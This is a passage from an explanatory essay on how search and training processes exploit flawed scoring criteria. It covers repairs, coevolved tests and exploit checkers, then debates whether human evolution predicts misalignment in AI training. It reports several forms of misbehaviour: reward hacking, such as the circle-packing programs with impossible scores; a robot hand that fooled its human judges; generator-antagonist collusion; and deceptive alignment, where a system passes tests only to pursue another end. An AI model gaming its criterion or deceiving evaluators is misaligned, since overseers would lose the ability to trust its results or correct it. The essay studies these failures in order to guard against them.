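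### What made other repairs final

Some repairs stopped the exploit with a single change. Sims's settling period and the shuffled food in Ellefsen's experiment each removed what had let the exploit score well.

Designers can also remove the means of gaming the test. Researchers trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that confines plasma with magnetic coils. Dharna and colleagues report that the controller kept the plasma stable partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The plant's physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed the network's access to those coils and retrained it. The network learned to control the plasma without them. Because the team removed the coils, it didn't need a formula for acceptable strain, which would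 have been one more quantity to game.

In the 2005 video game NERO, players evolve teams of robots and put up walls to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots kept evolving a wiggle that carried them up the walls. A little-known bug in the game engine made this possible, and once the developers dealt with it, the robots walked around the walls.

Fixing one bug leaves any others open to exploitation. Bowen Baker and colleagues trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek, again by reinforcement learning. The first playground had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. This worked, but the physics engine had other faults. The seekers later learned to climb on a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let players push themselves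 along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to shove ramps out through the outer wall so the seekers couldn't use them.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar sequence in combat exercises based on the game StarCraft II. Programs earned reward for damaging enemy units, including units whose shields grow back, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again. After the developers patched this, they say, the programs learned to walk their units out of the area they controlled, which handed the units to the game's fairly competent built-in player. However, Jakob Foerster, who supplied the second story, places it in the first experiments without any added reward for damage. The case may therefore show two versions of a test with separate faults rather than an exploit caused by a repair.

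Fixing one exploit can also expose others that it had hidden. When one exploit scores far above the rest, its copies fill the population, and lower-scoring exploits die out before anyone sees them. A new exploit that appears after a repair therefore doesn't necessarily mean the repair made things worse.

If a run exploits no flaws after a repair, that is only weak evidence that none are left. Suppose a test has five flaws and a run has a 20% chance of finding each one, independently. A run then finds at least one flaw 67% of the time ($1 - 0.8^5$). After the designer fixes one flaw, a run finds at least one of the remaining four 59% of the time and misses them all 41% of the time. Three runs in a row would miss them all only about 7% of the time, so repeating the search after a repair is much more informative than running it once.

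### Varied and held-out tests

Changing the test between candidates or generations removes any advantage that depends on part of the test staying the same. Random inputs, for example, stopped the Avida organisms' strategy of stalling on particular numbers from working. But designers can vary only the conditions they think of. Random tests also add luck to the score, as Ofria's second version did, and a candidate that needs to be lucky only once loses little by relying on chance.

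A held-out test also becomes less reliable the more often designers reuse it. Suppose a designer repairs a search 20 times, and each version produces a winner that can solve exactly half of all possible cases. The designer tests every winner on the same 100 held-out cases. Chance spreads the results around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 59%. If the designer keeps that version and reports its score, the nine extra points are due to luck. With 200 versions, the best would score about 64%.

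Larger or fresh test sets reduce this effect. With 10,000 held-out cases instead of 100, the best of 20 equally good winners would score only about 51%. The designer can also set aside a final batch of cases and use it once, after choosing the version to keep.

New cases don't help if the held-out test shares a fault with the test used for selection. The cache rules that discarded nothing also did well in a full test, because that test had the same fault as the search's evaluator. A held-out test should therefore use a different method of measurement as well as new cases, for example by counting the tokens that remain in memory instead of relying on the list that the rule returns.

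### Tests that evolve with the candidates

A designer can evolve new tests instead of writing them by hand. In 1990 Danny Hillis used this method on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the numbers at two positions in a sequence if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to sort any input with as few comparisons as possible. The best network anyone had designed for 16 numbers used 60 comparisons.

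A network that correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any numbers. There are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, such sequences for 16 positions, so a complete test is possible, but running it on every network in every generation would have been very slow. Hillis used small samples of test cases instead. When he evolved only the networks, his best one needed 65 comparisons.

He then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a small set of test cases, and it scored well if the networks it met failed to sort them. If most networks failed to sort a certain kind of sequence, parasites containing it multiplied, so networks that could sort it gained an advantage. Once those networks had spread, parasites scored better with other sequences. The best network from this search used 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

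The four comparisons saved are good evidence that coevolved tests can help, although Hillis gave every network the same first 32 comparisons, copied from the start of the best known designs. He could also check a finished network on all 65,536 sequences and catch any failure the parasites had missed. Most engineering tasks don't allow such a complete check.

Coevolution can stall when one side gets too far ahead. If the parasites evolve cases that every network fails, all the networks score zero, and selection cannot favor any of them. The same happens to the parasites if the networks pass every test. Researchers call this disengagement, and both populations then drift until chance restores a difference in scores. In 2004, John Cartlidge and Seth Bullock proposed giving the highest reward to tests that defeat many candidates, rather than to the hardest tests, which defeat the most. This lets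 some candidates keep succeeding, but the designer has to decide how hard the tests should be.

PAIRED, a method from reinforcement learning that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, deals with the same problem by subtraction. One program generates practice levels for two learners, a protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and an antagonist. The generator's reward is

$$\text{antagonist's reward} - \text{protagonist's reward}.$$

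Suppose a learner earns 10 points for solving a level. An impossible level, which neither learner can solve, gives the generator $0 - 0 = 0$, and a trivial level, which both solve, gives it $10 - 10 = 0$. The generator gets 10 points only from a level that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

Subtracting the scores opened another loophole when Dennis's team tried the method on simulated robots. Instead of building levels, the generator changed the resistance of the robot's joints as it moved. It appeared to tell the two learners apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. This widened the gap in their scores, but the gap didn't reflect what the protagonist still had to learn, and the training failed.

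Dharna and colleagues call this collusion, since the generator and the antagonist both receive more reward when the gap widens. The team never fully established how the generator distinguished the learners. Perhaps the learners had begun to move differently, so that the robot's position revealed which one was in control. If so, a natural repair would be to fix the forces before each trial and give both learners the same ones, so that the generator couldn't respond to either.

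### A second program that looks for exploits

The critique agent in AlphaEvolve inspects an experiment before it starts. Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' system, instead inspects each candidate program during the search. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate language-model agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that this agent flags can't become parents.

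Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on a circle-packing problem in which a program places 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square and is scored on the sum of their radii. They ran every setting twice with the same budget of 40 million tokens. The checker was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a fairly cheap model. In the table, program counts and the share flagged are averages over the two runs, and each score is the better of the two.

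| Model writing the programs | Checker | Programs | Flagged | Best score recorded | Best score after dropping those above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Off | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

Without the checker, the stronger model's search recorded scores of over 10 billion, which no arrangement of circles could produce. The checker kept programs with such scores from winning. Once Ishibashi and colleagues had dropped the impossible scores, the stronger model's best result was the same with and without the checker. In a variant where the agents could look up earlier attempts, the checker flagged 16.6% of programs, and the best valid score was slightly lower with it (2.63110) than without it (2.63599).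 These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that the checker also improved the stronger model's results.

For the weaker model, the checker flagged nothing, and the best scores were lower with it on. Checking uses tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. But each setting had only two runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

A much simpler check would have caught the scores of over 10 billion. Circles that don't overlap can't have a total area greater than the square's, which is 1. For 26 circles, this limits the sum of the radii to $\sqrt{26/\pi}$, or about 2.88, so any higher score must be false. This limit wouldn't catch a program that falsely reported 2.7, but a checker that reads the code might. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the checker missed an exploit or flagged a legitimate program, so its value for these less obvious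 cases is unknown.

Which exploits a checker misses can matter more than how many it misses. Suppose exploits have three times as many offspring as honest candidates, and the checker misses one exploit in ten. If every exploit has the same chance of being missed in each generation, the ratio of exploits to honest candidates changes by a factor of $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ per generation, and exploits die out. If the checker instead reliably catches nine kinds of exploit and always misses the tenth, the ratio of that tenth kind to honest candidates triples every generation, as if there were no checker.

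ACES, which evolves a varied collection of programming puzzles, shows how a checker can acquire such a blind spot. When its developers started it with only three puzzles, the model that wrote new ones began to put comments at the top of its code listing the skills the puzzle supposedly required. The model that labelled the puzzles copied the skills from the comments without analysing the code. The developers then removed the comments before showing it the code. A checker like Vesper's also reads code written by another model, so removing comments first would be a sensible precaution.

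### Human judges

On Picbreeder, a person picks which pictures become the parents of the next generation. Kenneth Stanley's picture of an alien face evolved into a picture of a car this way. Nobody has to write down what makes a picture good, and the person can change their mind when something unexpected appears. If the goal is a picture that this person likes, their judgement is hardly a proxy.

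Human judges are slow, however. A search with 100 candidates per generation produces 50,000 candidates over 500 generations, and at five seconds each, a judge would need about 69 hours to review them. People also have to judge by what they can see, which is a problem when appearance isn't the goal.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using human judgements instead of a written reward. Every so often, a person watched two short video clips of the robot and chose the one that looked closer to success. The system inferred a reward function from these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot on it. The camera showed the scene from only one angle, and the robot learned to hold its claw between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping the object when it wasn't touching it.

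The human judges made reasonable choices, but the picture they saw gave them too little information about depth. Christiano's team added visual cues that made depth easier to judge, and report that this dealt with the problem. More judges or more careful ones would probably have helped less, since they would all have seen the same misleading picture.

Krcah's poles also show the value of watching the creatures move. The scores suggested a tenfold improvement, but he saw the exploit as soon as he watched. Lehman and colleagues recommend regularly looking at simulated solutions for this reason. However, Krcah hadn't chosen parents by his opinion of how they moved, so nothing had favoured creatures that looked as if they were jumping, whereas human opinion shaped the training in the robot experiment and favoured whatever looked like a grasp.

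### Selecting on a check and diagnosing with it

A check that decides which candidates survive becomes part of the fitness criterion. Suppose 90 of the 100 top-scoring candidates in a search are exploits, and a check passes every genuine candidate but only 5% of exploits. The first time the designer applies it, 10 genuine candidates and on average 4.5 exploits remain, so the genuine share rises from 10% to 69%. But if the survivors reproduce by exact copying, and the check always gives the same result for identical candidates, every exploit in the next generation will pass. If those exploits still score higher than the genuine candidates, they will take over the population.

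If the designer uses the same check only for diagnosis, it doesn't affect which candidates reproduce. Exploits that fail the check have as many offspring as exploits that pass, so it would still catch about 95% of them at the end of the run. Exploits spread in the meantime, which wastes computing time, but the designer gets reliable evidence that the criterion has failed, and often an example of how.

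The check's remaining value depends on what the designer does next. The designer can find the cause and repair it, as Sims and Ellefsen's team did, which makes exploits less common in later runs. The designer can also discard the result and rerun the unchanged search until a winner passes, but this too selects for passing the check, with whole runs as the candidates. Suppose 20% of runs end in a genuine winner and the rest in exploits, 90% of which the check catches. A winner that passes is then genuine 71% of the time. If only 2% of runs end in a genuine winner, the figure falls to 17%, though the check is just as accurate. A designer who has discarded many failed runs should therefore put less trust in the one that passes than its result alone would suggest.

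Even repairing the criterion gradually makes a diagnostic check less informative. Each time the designer changes the criterion in response to the check, the remaining exploits are more likely to be ones the check can't detect, because those prompt no further repair. The effect is much slower than that of selection within a run, since a designer might make ten repairs in a project while the search chooses parents thousands of times.

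A check can safely go into the criterion if candidates can't pass it without achieving the goal, as with the complete test for sorting networks. Ofria first used the copying rate in the live population as a diagnostic measure, and he could tell from its rise that his first two tests had failed. His final version selected on that rate directly, which worked because it was the quantity he wanted to hold constant. A designer whose diagnostic measure is only a proxy would need a different diagnostic after starting to select on it.

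## Natural selection as an analogy for AI training

Writers on AI safety have long used human evolution as a warning about AI training, although natural selection, unlike a designed search, has no intended goal. Selection favoured traits that raised inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yet the humans it produced use contraception and rarely care how common their genes become. These writers argue that a developer who trains an AI system on some criterion may likewise get a system that pursues something else.

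Most AI training uses gradient descent rather than evolution. A developer writes a rule that scores a neural network's output, and a program calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect the score. The program then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats the process many times. Gradient descent resembles evolution mainly in that a score determines which changes stay.

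### Why people don't pursue genetic fitness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, sets out the evolutionary side of the argument in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Before the twentieth century no human had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so no one could have pursued it deliberately. An animal can't work out that eating sugar in autumn builds the fat it needs to survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can enjoy the taste. Selection therefore favoured brains that reward behaviour immediately, using signals that correlated with reproduction in ancestral conditions. When humans became able to plan, they used that ability to get more of what they already enjoyed.

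Yudkowsky thinks a creature that cared only about its genetic fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it had concluded that eating leads to descendants, and it wouldn't have sex with birth control. Selection didn't produce one because adding planning to the existing rewards was a far smaller change than replacing them. He points out that a human programmer could have rewritten the whole system. He uses the contrast to explain human nature, but it also counts against treating evolution as a model of what programmers will do.

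Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) generalised the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it internally searches possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching, so it isn't an optimiser, although the person who designed it was. Most organisms, such as plants, follow fixed rules that selection has favoured. Humans also plan, which lets them do things that selection had not previously favoured or weeded out, such as building computers or deciding not to have children.

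Training could likewise produce a network that runs its own search, with an objective that nobody wrote. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny, and they give separate arguments about machine learning.

### Two gaps

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "outer alignment" for the problem of making the training criterion match the intended goal. For example, suppose a robot is meant to find its way out of buildings, but in training it earns a point for reaching any door. If it heads for the door of a broom cupboard, it meets the criterion but not the goal.

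They illustrate a second gap with a robot trained in mazes where every door is red. In these mazes, a robot that pursues red things scores the same as one that pursues doors. In a building with blue doors and a red fire extinguisher, the robot that pursues red things heads for the fire extinguisher. The gap is between the criterion and what the trained system pursues, and closing it is called inner alignment.

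Karl Sims's falling towers and the schedules that left out 297 of 300 transactions are examples of the outer gap, between what the designer wanted and what the criterion rewarded. The inner gap, between the criterion and what the trained system pursues, can't occur in a controller made of twelve numbers, because such a controller doesn't pursue anything. Where it does occur, it happens because training, like selection in the dispute over polar bears, can't favour one of two traits that always occur together. The designer has to include cases where the two traits are separated, for example by painting some doors blue so that doors no longer all share one colour.

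Natural selection can illustrate only the inner gap, between the criterion and what the selected system pursues, because it has no designer whose goal the criterion could miss. Even there the analogy fits loosely, since inclusive genetic fitness is a biologist's summary and not a written rule. A person who uses contraception departs from that summary but hasn't failed at a goal anyone set.

*Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the outer gap with cases that have a designer. It pairs the aggressive hens with Enron, the energy company, which fired the lowest-rated 10% of its staff every year and gave the top performers huge raises and bonuses. Traders could improve their ratings by gaming the numbers or undermining colleagues. One reader objected that bad incentives explain this without any evolution, and that seems largely right. Traders understood the ratings,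 as the rat catchers understood the price of a tail, and could change their behaviour without anyone being fired.

The essay's main lesson, which is more useful than its Enron example, is that whoever sets up a selection process gets "*an* evolution" whose strength and character depend on the set-up. Ten generations of picking the top 10% won't do what 3.85 billion years of natural selection did. The same warning applies to Yudkowsky's argument about contraception, because gradient descent differs from both processes.

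### Whether selection has a target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objects to the analogy for the reason given in the title. His example is the peppered moth. Pale moths were well hidden in England until soot blackened the cities. Dark moths then did better, until the air cleared and pale ones returned. "Fitness" rose each time only in the sense that the colour selection favoured became more common.

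He sharpens the point with a breeder who likes pale moths. Out of 100 moths, the breeder keeps all the pale ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If every chosen moth contributes 100 sex cells, each copy of the pale gene leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark gene leaves 32.5. These averages are the fitnesses of the two genes, but they only measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness.

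Sotala also doubts that contraception broke a link between sex and children. Foraging peoples limited their families long before it, often by infanticide or neglect. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of one set of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sexual desire alone was never enough to raise a child. People also had to want children and want to protect them, and most still do. In a 2022 poll he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted them. On his account, selection gave humans many desires, which they weigh according to circumstances, and humans still act on that mixture. An AI system trained consistently to care about human values would resemble humans selected to care for their children, which is a fairly encouraging precedent.

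A long comment under the post accepts most of these facts but rejects the conclusion. Each moth colour that selection favoured spread because it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to being the target than any colour is. A breeder, by contrast, chooses the colour first and makes reproduction depend on it. The inner gap can also exist without a fixed target. When programs learn a game by playing one another, a tactic that wins early on can stop winning once the others learn to answer it, and training can still produce drives that differ from a drive to win.

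The commenter also distinguishes drives that nearly determine a behaviour, such as breathing, from abstract ones, such as curiosity or the fear of death. Reasoning determines how people act on an abstract drive, so the same drive can produce entirely new behaviour when circumstances change. For example, humans had always hated disease, but this led them to eradicate smallpox only recently.

In reply, Sotala accepts that a system trained to do something in one setting may not keep doing it in another, but he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives reason to expect AI behaviour to become unrecognisable. He argues that our ancestors would understand why we wanted to get rid of smallpox.

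They probably would, but that compares modern humans with earlier humans, who had the same drives. The inner gap concerns whether those drives still produce what selection used to favour. The robot in the building with blue doors, for example, still pursues red exactly as it did before. Sotala's precedent is reassuring only if training has already instilled the right thing, which is the point in dispute. He does succeed against the stronger claim, because we can't use the distance between human behaviour and genetic fitness to predict how far an AI system's behaviour will be from its training criterion.

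### Lifetimes and training runs

The stronger claim is called the "sharp left turn", a term the AI researcher Nate Soares used in 2022 for a moment when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, quotes Soares's prediction along with Yudkowsky's explanation, which is that false beliefs get corrected because they produce wrong predictions, but nothing corrects an objective that agrees with the criterion in every training case. In the maze, a robot with a wrong map bumps into walls and loses points, while a robot that pursues red loses none.

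Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the sudden rise in human abilities had causes that AI training lacks. Genes set up a brain, which then learns for itself. If a brain makes two adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them for every generation of selection. In other animals, death wipes out nearly all of that learning. Humans pass some on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Culture caused the sudden rise by removing a bottleneck that AI developers never had, since they put most of their computing into training one large network instead of millions of short-lived ones.

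The two levels also matter for objectives. Genes influence what a person finds rewarding, but they can't intervene when a child learns habits that will reduce its fitness. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the same network whose behaviour the developer is scoring. Pope argues that to get the same result as evolution for the same reasons, a developer would have to build a second learning process inside the first, leave human values out of its training signal, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

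Pope also denies that humans were "trained" in the ancestral world and then "deployed" in the modern one. The brain of someone born today learns from today's world. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two robots trained in different mazes than one robot moved between mazes, so we should expect them to behave differently. This is a good correction, though it doesn't cover every case. Many adults who had grown up before the contraceptive pill existed began using it as soon as it became available. He can answer that adult brains keep learning, but whatever those adults learned didn't bring their behaviour back in line with genetic fitness.

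Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. Critics answered that hardly any argument from past cases would meet this standard, because the mechanisms always differ somewhere. They have a point about his claim of "no evidence", since Hubinger and colleagues' existence proof doesn't depend on matching mechanisms. Mechanisms do have to match if evolution is used to predict how suddenly or how badly AI training will go wrong.

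Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out how people, besides passing ideas on, judge which ones make sense, discard the others and build on what is left. An AI system that could do all of this would keep inventing options that its training never contained, much as humans invented ice cream and hormonal birth control. Its circumstances would then differ from its training conditions even if nobody put it in a new environment. Byrnes also considers human evolution a poor analogy for AI, but he is still mostly pessimistic. He attributes part of the dispute to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems will work and how much people will supervise them.

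### Eight billion people

Others deny that the human case was a failure. Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by the number of gene copies and finds humans more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if brains that pursue their own ends tended to ruin their species, the fossil record should contain other animals that reached civilisation and then stopped reproducing because of their intelligence, but he knows of none. He doesn't treat childless individuals as counterevidence, because selection always works through many failures.

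A critic who writes as TekhneMakre replied that selection doesn't favour large numbers. It favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals, and the two can conflict. Suppose a gene gives each carrier 0.1 extra offspring but lowers everyone's reproduction as it spreads. If a fraction $p$ of the population carries it, the average numbers of offspring might be

$$\text{carriers: } 1.1 - 0.3p \qquad \text{others: } 1 - 0.3p.$$

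Carriers of the gene always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so it spreads to the whole population. By then each organism leaves only 0.8 offspring, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation. Aggressive hens lower the output of a whole cage in the same way. Cannell answered that groups and species also compete, and that selection at those levels holds such genes back. TekhneMakre thinks selection among species is too weak to matter much here.

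TekhneMakre and Cannell took up the question again in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre argued that the size of the human population doesn't show what people are trying to achieve. Technology brings food and safety, which are useful for almost any purpose, so a species that can plan would multiply for a while whatever its goals were. If men were trying to spread their genes, they would be lining up to donate to sperm banks. Cannell replied that a few men do go to extraordinary lengths to donate, and that calling the growth temporary assumes the disaster that the argument is supposed to prove.

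TekhneMakre has the stronger argument here. Both views predict a growing population up to now, so the growth is weak evidence for either. A comment under Cannell's post offers a counterexample by suggesting total body mass as the measure of success. Cattle outrank humans by that measure because people breed them for food, so their success shows what farmers want rather than what cows pursue.

But TekhneMakre also gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no view about which futures are good. TekhneMakre now calls the human case "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected for one thing and produced a planner that pursues another. "Values-misaligned" describes the case where an agent makes another agent whose pursuits override its own. Only the second kind disappoints anyone, and it is the kind that AI developers fear.

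### What changes when a designer stays

The largest difference between nature and an AI developer may be that the developer is still there after training starts and can test the result before relying on it. For example, a developer can put the robot in a maze with blue doors as soon as it finishes training. According to a comment under *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, microbiologists who want a particular mutant commonly take 20 to 100 survivors of a selection experiment, test them until they find a few that are just right and destroy the rest. Human evolution had no such step. How our ancestors would have used contraceptives couldn't affect which of them reproduced, because there were no contraceptives.

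Such tests show only behaviour, however. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, and two systems can behave alike in every test while pursuing different goals. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the criterion and satisfies it only as a means to some other end. More tests of the same sort wouldn't expose such a system, since passing them would serve that end too. Deceptive alignment requires a system that can model its own training, which no gene or walking robot can do.

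Developers also choose the environment and can change it on purpose, whereas English attitudes to soot had nothing to do with moths. For example, a designer who suspects that a robot is following colour can repaint the doors. This approach is limited by the designer's imagination and, if Byrnes is right, by the new situations that a capable system creates for itself.

Being able to change the criterion is a more ambiguous advantage. In the dialogue, TekhneMakre describes developers who keep whatever makes an AI system do something impressive and patch whatever goes noticeably wrong. If they could keep patching forever, the result would eventually express what they want, but they may well build a very powerful system long before then. Meanwhile, their approval becomes part of the criterion, so selection favours whatever looks right to them, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp.

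Approval also takes time. Suppose ten reviewers can each read 100 of a system's outputs a day. If the system produces 1,000 a day, they can read them all. If it produces a million, they can read only one in a thousand. A type of harmful output that occurs once in 10,000 would then occur about 100 times a day, but the reviewers would see one only every ten days on average, after about 1,000 had gone out. Automated reviewers would read more, but they would have the same blind spots as other automated checkers.

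Finally, a developer can stop, throw the network away and train another. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay advises anyone who wants to harness evolution to make sure they can throw away their mistakes. The advantage lasts only while the developer can still do this, and a developer who publishes a network's parameters can't recall the copies. In Soares's scenario, the failure first appears in a system that can threaten the whole world, which leaves nobody to start again. Cannell accepts that his optimism is weaker here, because it relies on many systems whose differences average out. He compares a single AI system taking over to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic.

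Natural selection can continue to correct behaviour that reduces fitness, without anyone noticing a problem. If a heritable taste for large families gave people 10% more children, it would spread from 1% of a population to half in about 49 generations, ignoring the complications of sexual inheritance. That is some 1,200 years, so inventions such as the pill can change behaviour much faster than selection can correct it. Once a network's training ends, the criterion no longer affects its behaviour, and only a person, or a system that a person has set up, can correct it.

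| | Natural selection | Breeding | Genetic algorithm | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that the result could miss | None | The breeder's | The designer's | The developer's |
| What the result pursues | In some animals, food, mates, safety and so on | The animal's own ends | Usually nothing | Disputed; perhaps an objective of its own |
| Inspection before further use | None | Each animal, by eye | Any candidate, though often only the winners | Behaviour; internal workings only in part |
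| Change of criterion | Conditions shift, in response to nobody's wishes | Between generations | At any time | At any time during training |
| Choice of environment | None | Housing, feed, company | Complete in a simulator | Training data and tasks |
| Stopping and restarting | Impossible | If the old stock survives | Easy | Possible, at great cost for large networks |
| Repair after release | Slow, through further selection | Difficult once animals run wild | Depends on the use | Retraining, if the developer still controls every copy |

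On these points, breeding is a closer comparison for AI training than human evolution is. A breeder has a goal that the selection criterion can fail to capture, and the animals have drives that the breeder didn't design. Breeders still get much of what they select for. The Russian foxes did become tame, and American cows gave twice as much milk in 1965 as in 1905. But the animals take years to change, can be confined, and don't know what the breeder is looking for, so the precedent weakens as AI systems lose these features.

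Human evolution still supports the narrower claim that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce planners who pursue another. A developer therefore can't infer what a network pursues from the score it earned. Human evolution can't be used to estimate how often such mismatches occur, because it is a single case and its mechanism differs from that of AI training. It is also no evidence about the outer gap, between what a developer wants and what the criterion rewards, though breeding and genetic algorithms provide plenty of that evidence. The size of the human population is not a reason for optimism about AI either, because a large number of copies doesn't give a developer the particular outcome they want.

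Human use of contraception doesn't by itself show that AI training will lead to catastrophe, because AI developers can test how a system behaves in new conditions, and natural selection had no developer to test humans this way. This difference doesn't establish that AI training is safe. Safety depends on whether developers test the conditions in which a system will later act, whether they can distinguish a system that shares their goal from one that only behaves as they want, and whether they can still withdraw the system if they discover that it doesn't share their goal.
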